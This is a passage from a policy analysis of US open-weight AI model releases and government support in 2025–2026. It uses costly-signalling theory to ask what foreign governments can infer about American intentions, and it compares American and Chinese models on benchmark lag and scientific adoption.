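Patell and Guest give an example of the same habit from AI. DeepMind, a London company with an American owner, Alphabet, had built AlphaGo, a program with superhuman strength at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with the power of the American state. Patell and Guest warn that America's adversaries may wrongly believe the government and AI companies are closely linked, but they also point out that the links could become closer. Suspicion of coordination is therefore sometimes reasonable, as it was with OpenAI's data centres in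 Abu Dhabi, though it was a poor guess about gpt-oss.

### What foreign observers wrote in 2025

Few foreign reactions are on the public record, and many come from people who stood to gain from a particular interpretation. They still allow a rough check on these arguments.

Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, published its assessment on 29 July, a week before gpt-oss came out. It was surprised that the White House insisted on open models, but not that the motive was to counter China. It wrote that the intention was "presumably" for other countries to choose American models over Chinese ones. It was more confident that Washington saw the rest of the world as a market and wanted to "tie partners into dependent tech ecosystems", much as Microsoft Office had done.

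This gives some support to the case for clarity. Chatham House easily saw that the Americans wanted their technology used abroad. It did not need to separate national from commercial motives to reach its main worry, because a country can become dependent whichever motive is behind the offer. But the institute did not ask whether Washington would keep supporting open models if American companies lost interest, and the answer to that does depend on the motive.

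It also said that American AI companies had until then kept their technology "under proprietary lock and key", although Meta, Google and Microsoft had all published weights. Even well-informed analysts in an allied country had made a mistake of the kind Jervis described, by treating a divided industry as united.

Chinese officials said less about open models. On 24 July a journalist from the news agency AFP asked China's foreign ministry about the AI Action Plan. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that the emphasis "should not be on confrontation and competition" and did not mention open models, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (2025). He could have said the same of almost any American AI policy, so his answer is poor evidence of what Beijing concluded from this one.

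Two days later Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan (2025), *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). Li named states and companies together as possible monopolists, which is consistent with seeing them as partners. But he was also announcing a Chinese-led body to promote cooperation on AI and open-source development, which gave him a reason to present others as exclusive. The open-weight release of gpt-oss ten days later was evidence against that portrayal.

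Chinese experts were sometimes more explicit about the ties between American companies and their government. In *Behind America's New AI Policy*, published through Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao (2025) wrote that technology executives had entered the Trump administration and brought about a "deeper integration of national policy and industry interests". Xiao also described Stargate as a national initiative that the administration had launched and that had secured investment from OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Stargate was the companies' own venture, although it had political support and President Trump announced it at the White House.

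Xiao's article complicates Jervis's hypothesis in one respect. Xiao presents the state as leading the companies when describing Stargate, but presents the technology industry as shaping the state when discussing the executives. These accounts correspond roughly to H1 and H2, and Xiao did not choose between them. Both assume that government and industry act as one, which is the assumption that the evidence on gpt-oss supports least.

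Another commentary, China-US Focus' *US and Chinese AI Strategies*, went further, claiming that both countries' July 2025 plans signalled "centralized, top-down coordination". This was wrong about the American plan's policy on open models, which left developers to decide whether to make their models open.

Xiao's article appeared on 10 September, five weeks after the release of gpt-oss, and covered deregulation, data centres, chips, industry and the armed forces. It mentioned neither gpt-oss nor the White House's support for open models. One omission proves little, but it suggests that an observer may give the two moves hardly any attention, a possibility missing from both the case for clarity and the case for confusion. A Chinese analyst who cared mainly about whether the United States would hold China back had good reason to concentrate on chips.

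That concern lasted into 2026, when President Xi Jinping chided the United States at the Shanghai conference for its curbs on sharing technology, according to PBS's *China’s Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reported that its deputy director, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, argued that three successive American administrations had all assumed China was their main competitor in AI. Free American models had evidently not softened that view, and the two moves gave Chinese observers little reason to change it.

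Chatham House saw an opportunity for Britain and similar countries to build their own products on open models without upsetting their closest allies. They would already have the weights, so they would need little trust in American intentions. The institute doubted that many governments would manage this, because they would have to find the money and political will quickly, and many would struggle to turn down a deal with one of the dominant American providers.

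## What the two moves cost, and who paid

A ministry can look at what Washington has already given up for open models, though it can't observe whether Washington would keep supporting them against the wishes of American companies. Cost matters because it can keep a government that does not value open models from acting like one that does. Yoder points out that a convincing signal must be costly for a dishonest sender, one that wants credit for intentions it does not have, but need not cost an honest sender anything.

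### Four kinds of cost

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they face only if they back down, usually through a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. They can also sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

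In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Kai Quek noted that the two methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later. The other possible combinations of these features give two more kinds of cost, which Quek called instalment costs and reducible costs. CSET applied all four kinds to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example from international relations | CSET's example from AI |
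|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks the commitment | A public threat | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | At once | None | Building a nuclear base in an allied country | Building test facilities |
| Instalment | Later | None | Maintaining that base | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At once | The sender recovers some of the cost by doing what it said | Building bomb shelters, which make a threatened war less costly | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

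Quek also tested how people respond to these costs. In 2017, 1,707 American adults read about an imaginary country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. Making the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 was extremely costly. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low, but sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs did so only when they were high. Officials may judge offers of cooperation differently from how these participants judged threats, but the results suggest that a small cost does not always make a signal more believable.

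Jervis had drawn a related distinction in 1970, between signals and indices. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* that signals are easy for an actor to produce, while indices demand too much of the actor, or are too much a part of what it is, to be faked. "Signal" usually has a broader meaning that includes actions requiring a sacrifice. Altman's praise of democratic values is a signal in Jervis's sense. OpenAI's dependence on selling access to closed models is closer to an index, because the company could not easily disguise or change it. A ministry trying to guess what OpenAI will publish next should give the business model more weight than Altman's praise.

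### The costs compared

To use these ideas, the ministry needs to compare its hopes with the less welcome possibility that Washington wants dominance. Dominance here means that other countries would depend on American AI and Washington could use that dependence to pressure them.

Officials themselves used the word "dominance". Trump's order on AI exports aimed to "secure our continued technological dominance" (Federal Register), and the Action Plan's introduction, which Chiang reproduces, refers to "the President's vision of global AI dominance". They may have meant only that American companies should lead the market. Still, it is hard to argue that a government seeking dominance would have avoided the policies that this one adopted in the name of dominance.

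| | gpt-oss release | Action Plan's endorsement | Export programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the actor gave up | Control over two models and some sales of similar paid ones | A little freedom to turn against open models without criticism | Staff time, diplomatic effort and the risk of losses on loans and insurance |
| Who paid | OpenAI | The White House, in reputation | Mainly US taxpayers |
| Kind of cost | Sunk, but OpenAI could earn it back | Weakly tied hands | Small instalments, plus loans that borrowers should repay |
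| Can the actor reverse it? | Not for these models, but OpenAI can stop releasing new ones | Yes, with a new policy | Mostly, by ending new support or refusing export licences |
| Would a government seeking dominance have done the same? | It would probably have welcomed the release, since the best models stayed closed | Yes | Yes |

### What OpenAI paid

OpenAI would have had to pay for training gpt-oss even if it had kept the models and sold access to them, so by releasing them it mainly gave up future sales and control. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety problems in the models, a small sum for a company that had just won a large defence contract. The lost sales could have been larger, but outsiders have no good way to estimate them.

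OpenAI expected something in return for the release, writing in its announcement that open models "complement our hosted models". The release therefore resembles a reducible cost, except that in Quek's examples the sender recovers its money by doing what it said it would do. OpenAI could recover its money by selling GPT-5 to developers who had started with gpt-oss, even if it never published another open model. It had a reason to keep publishing them, though not a strong one, because it might lose some of those developers if gpt-oss went out of date.

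The permanence of the release does not make it a sacrifice. A shop can't take back its free samples either, and it gives them away to sell more. Permanence is still valuable to the ministry, because a ministry that has downloaded gpt-oss can keep it, whatever OpenAI's or Washington's motives were. Patell and Guest's idea of a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes some later action very difficult or impossible, helps explain this value.

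A government that wanted to be able to cut off every American model abroad would have had some reason to object to the release, but only a weak one. gpt-oss was less capable than OpenAI's best models from the first day. Most leverage over foreign users comes from control of newer models, and OpenAI kept that control.

Open-weight releases may also harm people outside the company. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models such releases mathematically and assumes that a private developer weighs its profit against only part of the harm its model causes. The rest falls on victims of misuse, who had no say in the release. OpenAI's tests suggested that gpt-oss would add little to existing dangers, but if they were wrong, this harm could be the largest loss of all. That would still not be evidence of American generosity, because neither OpenAI nor the government would have borne the loss.

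### What the government paid

The White House's endorsement could have committed it to the policy only if someone would punish it for abandoning it, and voters were unlikely to. Yoder argues that the public often cares more about its country looking resolute than about keeping cooperative promises to others, and cites experiments in which breaking an assurance brought leaders no penalty, or a smaller one than failing to carry out a threat. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei which found that such penalties can make assurances credible.

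The endorsement had real but small political consequences for the White House. It had hardly made a promise it could break, because officials had left releases to developers and attached no money to their recommendations. If it had reversed itself, American start-ups that relied on open models would probably have complained, as would Meta, which had lobbied for them. The endorsement probably also disappointed the officials who, Semafor had reported, were worried about China.

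Allies can also punish a broken assurance, but Yoder notes that this works only if they have an alternative. Poland could switch to a French or Chinese model, but it would be much less willing to let a dispute over software damage its defence relationship with the United States.

Declarations are also poor evidence about the distant future. Fearon, whom Yoder quotes, observed that tied hands bind leaders less well over long periods, because leaders and circumstances change. He thought this could leave sunk costs as the only practical way to signal long-term intentions. A ministry planning ten years ahead should therefore give more weight to Washington's spending than to its declarations.

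The export programme involved federal loans and insurance, but loans are meant to be repaid, and insurance pays only when something goes wrong. The final section of Trump's order also stated that it created no rights enforceable against the United States, so a company or ministry that relied on the programme could not use the order to sue if the support stopped.

The US government also kept control over who would benefit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes the packages as being for "allies and partners" and requires them to comply with export controls. The packages could contain closed models as well as open ones, so even heavy losses on the programme would have shown a commitment to American exports in general rather than to open weights.

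OpenAI therefore took the irreversible step at its own expense, hoping to profit from it, while the government committed itself to very little. Neither action shows what the government would give up to keep open models available.

Heavy public spending would have answered only part of the ministry's question. It would have shown that the government cared about open models, since an indifferent government would not spend a billion dollars on them, but not why it cared. Patell and Guest make this point about the much harder task of reassuring rivals who fear overwhelmingly powerful American AI. They argue that an aggressive state would also incur sunk and instalment costs, because it would have even more to gain from being left alone until it was ready to act. Similarly, a government that hoped to exploit foreign dependence on American models would gladly pay to create it.

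Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. The United States could place assets with a third party in escrow and lose them if it broke its commitment. For open models, Washington might deposit money that would go to a partner country if Washington ever blocked American developers from publishing new weights. They admit that such an escrow is far outside normal policy, and that the deposit would have to be larger than the gain from breaking the promise.

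### Did free weights show a willingness to share?

A defender of the American moves could reply that gpt-oss was free to Chinese users too, and that the White House endorsed open models without making an exception for China. A government determined to deny China every advantage would not have done that, so the moves seem to show at least some willingness to share.

How much they show depends on what Chinese users gained, and Commey's model offers a way to think about this. Suppose that an actor without access to a model would get an adequate substitute at a constant average rate of *λ* per year. The probability that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). If the model is worth *q* to that actor, publishing it adds an expected

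*q* × e^(−*λt*)

compared with keeping it closed. Commey's baseline for a sophisticated adversary is *λ* = 0.95, an average wait of just over a year. After one year, publication would still be adding 39 per cent of the model's value. With an average wait of three months, the figure falls to about 2 per cent, and an actor that already has a substitute gains nothing. The rates are illustrative, and the model treats a substitute as either adequate or not, which is too simple for language models.

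Chinese developers had already built R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. This made the release much less worrying for anyone concerned about helping China, and had also made it easier for OpenAI to justify on safety grounds.

Releasing gpt-oss-120b as a substitute for o3 or GPT-5 could still help Chinese developers. The model needed only one data-centre chip, which is especially useful in a country whose supply of chips Washington restricts. Chinese developers could also use its visible reasoning for distillation, and OpenAI had trained it with techniques informed by o3. The officials who worried about China therefore had reason for concern, but Chinese developers would have gained far more from the weights of o3 or GPT-5.

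OpenAI also had no practical way to publish weights for Poland without publishing them for China. Chinese access may have been a side effect that US officials accepted for the sake of influence elsewhere. The officials' policies on things they could withhold are better evidence of whether they wanted to share with China. On the day they endorsed open models, they reserved the export packages for allies and partners and recommended stricter enforcement of the chip controls. The endorsement shows that denying China was not their overriding priority, since they would tolerate a small Chinese gain, but it doesn't show that they wanted China to benefit.

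### Why a well-meaning government might also hold back

Yoder argues that reassuring other states often requires sacrifices, even from states that mean well. A state that reduces its army to show that it is peaceful also becomes more vulnerable to other enemies. Well-meaning states therefore tend to send weak signals, which states with worse intentions can easily copy. The United States gave up little in making the two moves, but this does not show that its intentions were bad.

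Publishing the weights of GPT-5 would have been a far more convincing signal than publishing gpt-oss. It would also have given hackers and hostile governments a permanent copy, and given away much of what OpenAI sold. Even an American government with entirely friendly intentions towards Poland would have had good reasons not to want that.

Washington could show its rivalry with China while giving up less. Yoder points out that a state preparing to stand firm in a dispute often benefits from its own costly signals, because the weapons it buys also make it stronger. Similarly, chip controls cost American companies sales, but Washington gets something it wants if they slow Chinese developers down.

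Yoder's discussion of free-riding gives another reason the government might have spent so little. A state that sincerely wants an open world economy may still keep its own tariffs high while a stronger state keeps markets open. In the late nineteenth century, Britain therefore had trouble telling whether the protectionist United States opposed free trade or supported it but was content to let Britain bear the burden of keeping markets open.

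American officials were in a comparable position in July 2025. They had known since May that OpenAI planned to release a strong open model that summer. Even if they valued open models highly, they had little reason to pay for something a company was about to give away, so the lack of government spending is only weak evidence that they did not care. The evidence would be stronger if American companies stopped publishing competitive models and the government still did not pay for any.

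## What followed: American releases, public money and adoption compared with Chinese models

By the spring of 2026 the American supply of open models looked less certain, although the White House's endorsement still stood. Meta had launched its new flagship as a closed model, and OpenAI had not followed gpt-oss with anything comparable. The later actions of companies and officials are better evidence of commitment than their 2025 announcements, because continuing a policy requires continued spending.

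### Meta closes its models and opens one again

Meta, the company that had lobbied hardest for open weights, began to move away from them as the government and OpenAI moved towards them. On 30 July 2025, a week after the AI Action Plan, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a public letter that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss six days later.

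Meta acted on that caution in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI group, without publishing the weights. Its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, was also closed at its release on 5 August. Five days later Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a good personal computer, and promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Patience (2026) judged in an analyst's note, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, that a change made within a working week looked more like a reaction than a strategic decision. Meta could also keep its promise without releasing the full model, since Zuckerberg had said that Meta would publish "some" models, and "an open weight version" of Muse Spark 1.2 need not be the complete one.

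Muse Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, the same as gpt-oss, without the conditions that Meta had attached to Llama. Patience argued that Meta gave up little revenue by doing this, because it was unlikely to sell much access to a model of that size when Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen were free. However, Meta learns nothing from copies running on other people's machines, whereas customers of its paid service can get a steep discount by letting it train on their prompts and the model's answers.

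Zuckerberg published a 14-page letter with the release, much of it addressed to officials in Washington. He asked for continued controls on chips, legal protection for distillation and fewer restrictions on the data that American developers of open models could train on. He also asked officials not to restrict foreign open models. Meta had a direct interest in protecting distillation, since it had distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. Patience observed that Meta had tied its model strategy to a policy outcome it did not control.

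For a foreign ministry, the changes of course matter more than the release itself. Patience thought a supplier that had changed its position twice within six months would worry any organisation planning several years ahead. Zuckerberg partly addressed this by giving Meta's independent directors authority over the safety criteria for releases. That could make the decisions more predictable, but the directors have yet to rule on a frontier model.

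### What OpenAI published after gpt-oss

OpenAI released more open-weight models for narrow tasks. ASCII.jp's *3強LLMの時代、Amazon BedrockはなぜマニアックなAIの品揃えにこだわるのか?* (2025) lists two, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, among the models Amazon added to its cloud service that December. Both are versions of gpt-oss that check text against a content policy the user writes. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal data.

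A ministry could use either, but neither replaces gpt-oss. OpenAI appears not to have released a general-purpose successor by early December 2026. The newest entries on OpenAI's release page in November were closed GPT-6 models and an image generator.

William Falcon had predicted that OpenAI would respond if its open model, gpt-oss, fell meaningfully behind. It did fall behind, and in December 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was already beating it on most measures in the government's tests. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and performed on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many benchmarks, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*.

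Neither of the main explanations of gpt-oss easily accounts for OpenAI's inaction. If the company had published weights chiefly to stop the world building on Chinese models, or because it was afraid of losing developers, it had more reason to do so in 2026 than in 2025. The second, commercial explanation fits better, though, because OpenAI would now have had to give away a stronger model. In 2025 it could beat the popular free models of gpt-oss's size with something weaker than its best products. To match Kimi K3, it would have had to release a model about as good as one it had recently been selling.

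There are also signs that attitudes are changing. Dean Ball, who had worked on the AI Action Plan and by then led OpenAI's strategic futures team, wrote on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", as quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. One executive's post is not company policy, but it contrasts sharply with Altman's hope, a year earlier, that the world would build on an open American stack.

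### The new American suppliers

Other American companies filled much of the gap. Thinking Machines, a start-up, released the 975-billion-parameter Inkling in July 2026. It also published a smaller version that fits on one of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. Arcee, also a start-up, built a family of open models called Trinity. Nvidia had been publishing small models and was preparing a new family by December, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*.

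The last and strongest release was Ergo, a model for programming and office work that Amazon published on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Anyone can download it, change it and build it into a commercial product if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026).

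Amazon's executives explained the release in commercial terms. Ron Diamant, a vice-president in the chip division, said there was "a miss in the market" because no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model (wording from Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race* (2026)). Google, Meta and OpenAI might have disputed that, but sixteen months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Amazon still thought people would believe the claim. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's advanced AI work, said customers wanted American open models because they were unsure about the security, regulation and continued availability of foreign ones.

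Proposals in Washington to restrict Chinese models made American alternatives more attractive to American businesses, so officials may have helped create demand for Ergo without asking Amazon for anything. A foreign observer would find it hard to tell this from a planned campaign.

| Developer | Open weights released after gpt-oss | Parameters | What the developer mainly sells |
|---|---|---|---|
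| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) and Privacy Filter (2026), both for narrow tasks | 117 billion and 21 billion; 1.5 billion | Access to closed models |
| Nvidia | Nemotron Nano 2 models (2025) | 9 billion and 12 billion | Chips |
| Arcee | Trinity family | Up to 400 billion | Models that customers run themselves |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling (July 2026) | 975 billion | A service for fine-tuning models |
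| Meta | Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | 30 billion | Advertising |
| Amazon | Ergo (December 2026) | 1.1 trillion | Cloud services |

The business interests in the last column explain much of the difference between the releases. Amazon earns money when customers run Ergo on its cloud, where it charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Nvidia gains from almost any model that keeps its chips in use. OpenAI, which depends most on selling access to models, released the least ambitious weights in the table.

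The American turn to open weights is therefore hard to describe as a single shift. The White House's position barely changed between July 2025 and December 2026, while Meta closed its models and reopened one, OpenAI retreated to specialised models and Amazon released a large general open model for the first time. The companies' businesses explain most of these differences, which a constant policy cannot. According to Big Technology, Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, wrote in July that open releases at large companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft are usually decisions by a few researchers that "can change next week". Within a month, Meta had reversed itself in five days.

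A ministry that relied on OpenAI's open models in 2025 is still waiting for the next general one. A ministry that relied on American developers as a group has done better, because Amazon had a reason to publish when OpenAI no longer did. But switching to Amazon's Ergo would have meant changing suppliers and perhaps hardware. At four bits per parameter, Ergo's weights would take up about 550 gigabytes, roughly seven times the memory of the single chip that can hold gpt-oss-120b. Many customers will find it easier to rent Ergo from Amazon, which is presumably part of why Amazon released it.

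### Energy Department projects

The government's most substantial support came through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department runs it and aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The department owns some of the world's largest computers, so it could offer open-model developers computing power, the resource they find hardest to afford.

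In May 2026 the Department of Energy chose Reflection AI, a start-up that wants to be the leading American developer of open-weight models, to supply models to its 17 national laboratories. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reported that the department gets models it can adapt to its own data, and Reflection gets to use the department's computing power in research projects that use its models. Axios did not give a dollar figure. Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, said that using a closed model for science would be like doing rocket science without being allowed to take the rocket apart.

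Reflection planned to publish a frontier open-weight model later in the year but had not yet done so, so the department was backing a supplier whose main product nobody outside the company could inspect. A government might take that risk to create an American developer that did not yet exist, which makes the decision somewhat better evidence of a strategy than buying a finished product would have been.

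On 7 August 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) went further and launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science. Arcee is its partner for the first, Genesis-Science-1. The department also invited companies, universities and laboratories to contribute finished open models, scientific training data, and help adapting the models to particular fields. It asked that contributed models have "transparent provenance". This comes closer to what Nathan Lambert had wanted for academics than gpt-oss or Muse Glimmer do, since OpenAI and Meta withheld their training data.

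The programme's short deadlines suggest urgency. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) set a first deadline of 14 August, one week after the announcement, for organisations offering data for the early stages of training. Those selected had until 28 August to deliver it. Offers of expert demonstrations, tests and practice tasks for the later stages were due by 25 August, with delivery by 14 September. The department expected to set new deadlines every three months.

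Each application must pass five checks: scientific fit, rights to the material, available experts, technical compatibility and a final selection. Contributors decide how the department may handle their material, so a model with open weights could still be trained on data that outsiders never see. The department offers contributors credit in the technical report and early access for evaluation. It does not mention payment or give a budget for the programme.

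Elsewhere in government, one sum has been published. On 14 August 2025, nine days after gpt-oss came out, the National Science Foundation announced $75 million for the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science, with another $77 million from Nvidia. That is many times the estimated $4 million of chip time that went into gpt-oss-120b, though the award has to cover much more than chips. It is small compared with what companies training frontier models spend.

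These projects go beyond the AI Action Plan, whose recommendations on open models came with no funding. Officials have committed computing time, staff and some money to producing open-weight models, and they will have to keep doing so for the projects to succeed. These commitments are therefore instalment costs, one of the four kinds of cost Quek describes.

A ministry in Manila should be careful about what it concludes from this, because the Energy Department wants better tools for American laboratories, and a government with no interest in spreading open models abroad might want those too. Foreigners can presumably download Genesis-Science-1 when it appears, but officials designed it for materials science and fusion research, not for tax offices or clinics. Suppose the ministry had put the probability that Washington has its own strategy of spreading open models, rather than simply backing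 its companies, at 0.67. If it thinks the programme is one and a half times as likely under such a strategy, this evidence would raise the probability to 0.75. A published budget or a model designed for foreign users could justify a larger change.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The White House had asked for "leading" American open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) offers a way to check whether it got them. For each major open release, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to have reached its score on an index that combines many tests. The open model's lag is the number of days between the two releases.

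| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

An open-weight model's lag behind the closed frontier grows every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost three months more.

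The first row shows that in July 2024, a year before the White House endorsed open models, the best American open model was 71 days behind the frontier. By this measure, the American position was worse at the end of 2026 than before the turn began. Two releases are limited evidence, and the significance of a six-month lag depends on how fast the frontier is moving. But there is no sign here that the endorsement brought American open models closer to the frontier.

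Other estimates of the overall gap vary. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide for a ministry whose tasks don't appear in public tests. Both Kimi and Ergo would look weaker on private tests, and the distance between them might change.

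Rankings also leave out the cost of running the models. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in September 2026, summarised a report on this by Mozilla, the browser maker, which campaigns for open models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends using at least 64 chips to serve it. Mozilla said the model was open but that most people who download it cannot afford to run it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model, and the best that fitted on one server scored 10 points below.

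That leaves room for gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer in offices with little hardware. American companies may be more competitive in models small enough to run there than comparisons of the highest-scoring models suggest, although Qwen is also strong in that group.

### Who uses the models

If Washington wanted the world to build on American models, their use matters more than their benchmark scores. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) counts the models that scientists used in their research, which measures use more directly than download counts do.

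Dunivin searched the full text of about 21 million papers for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to filter the matches. The first classifier checked that a name referred to the model, since words such as "Gemini" and "Falcon" have other uses. Another separated papers whose authors had used a model from those that only mentioned one. A third discarded statements in which authors disclosed using ChatGPT to help with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

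About 40 per cent of those papers used a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen. Dunivin paid most attention to these papers because they show which family an author chose, whereas a comparison of ten families is likely to include every well-known one.

| Model family | Share of 2026 papers using one family | Share of 2026 papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (China) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
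| Llama (US) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (US) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral (France) | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss (US) | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi (China) | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Open-weight models accounted for 44 per cent of the single-family papers in 2026, and Chinese models made up 61 per cent of those open-weight choices. Qwen alone made up half. Llama's share had fallen from 12 per cent in 2025. OpenAI's models appeared in 105 of 16,125 papers.

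This apparent defeat for the American effort partly reflects who was writing the papers. Dunivin estimated model choice by author group, adjusting for date and research field. When the first or last author worked at a Chinese institution, the probability of using a Chinese open-weight model in 2026 was 37.1 per cent. When neither had an observed link to China, it was 9.2 per cent, and the probability of using another open-weight model was 18.5 per cent. Scientists in this second group who chose open weights were therefore about twice as likely to use a non-Chinese model, usually an American one, as a Chinese one.

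The trend favours China even among authors with no link to the country, for whom the figure rose from 0.3 per cent in 2023 to 9.2 per cent. The 9.2 per cent may be too low, because Dunivin could find the authors' countries for only about 40 per cent of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, a much smaller proportion than for papers using closed models.

It is also a little early to judge gpt-oss from this study. Papers often appear many months after the research, and OpenAI's models had been out for less than eleven months when the data ended. Dunivin expected their share to rise. Ergo and Muse Glimmer came out too late to be counted.

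Commercial use shows a similar pattern. On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Tom's Hardware. But closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The figures are about a year apart, so they are not directly comparable, but they help to explain why OpenAI could tolerate losing the contest for free users.

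### Did American restrictions help Chinese open models?

Washington may have strengthened the Chinese open-model ecosystem it was trying to compete with. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that limits on chips and doubts about access to American services made open models more valuable in China, because developers there could run and improve them without anyone's permission.

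Their main test used GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted forks, the copies programmers make to use or change a project, in the five weeks before and after each of four American policy events. Three were rounds of export controls, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The fourth was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised chip-making in the United States. After these events, projects related to language models each gained 0.143 extra forks a week from programmers the researchers associated with China, and 0.012 from those associated with the United States.

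The difference is large in relative terms, but the method for telling the countries apart is weak. The researchers assigned a fork to China if it was made before 18:00 and to the United States if it was made later. GitHub records times in Universal Time, so the first group would include the whole European working day and the American morning. DeepSeek also released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, during the last of the four windows, which could have caused a burst of copying regardless of what the US government did.

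Jin and colleagues reasonably claim only that the pattern is consistent with their argument. All four policy events came before gpt-oss and the AI Action Plan, so the GitHub test cannot show how Chinese programmers responded to either. It does suggest that two American policies may work against each other, because chip controls may have pushed Chinese companies towards the free models that American companies then had to compete with.

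The same study found that scientists in both countries mention Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Dunivin found a wide difference, but the two studies measured different things. Jin and colleagues counted model names in titles and abstracts, while Dunivin looked in the full text for evidence that authors had used the models. An American paper may mention Qwen as a rival but use GPT. Jin and colleagues also found almost no references to Chinese models in American patents, although researchers at American companies discuss them freely in papers. The companies may avoid using the models in products, or may avoid admitting in legal documents that they use them.

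### Beijing's interests and those of Chinese companies

Foreign observers who find American motives hard to read face a similar problem with China. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, openness, cooperation and sharing. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 the same day. Anyone who suspected government coordination because gpt-oss came out thirteen days after the AI Action Plan would have more reason to suspect it here, although a Chinese company would not need government instructions to launch a product during the country's most prominent AI conference.

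Moonshot had good commercial reasons to publish the weights. Scientific American reported that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. It planned to release the weights by 27 July, which would let other companies run the model for customers Moonshot could not serve. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that open releases bring Chinese start-ups attention when they are looking for investors and staff.

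Webster lists different gains for the Chinese state: goodwill among foreigners who build on Chinese technology, business for Chinese cloud companies, and pressure on high American prices. The government's consent is easier to infer in China than in the United States. Beijing can stop a company from publishing weights, so officials must not have considered the 2026 releases by DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot an unacceptable risk.

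They might decide otherwise about later models. Webster warned against reading Xi's speech as an unconditional endorsement. The second of Xi's four points was that countries should be more aware of risk and keep AI secure and controllable, and Chinese leaders have long insisted on having both development and security. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026), published nine days before the speech, reported that officials had already met technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

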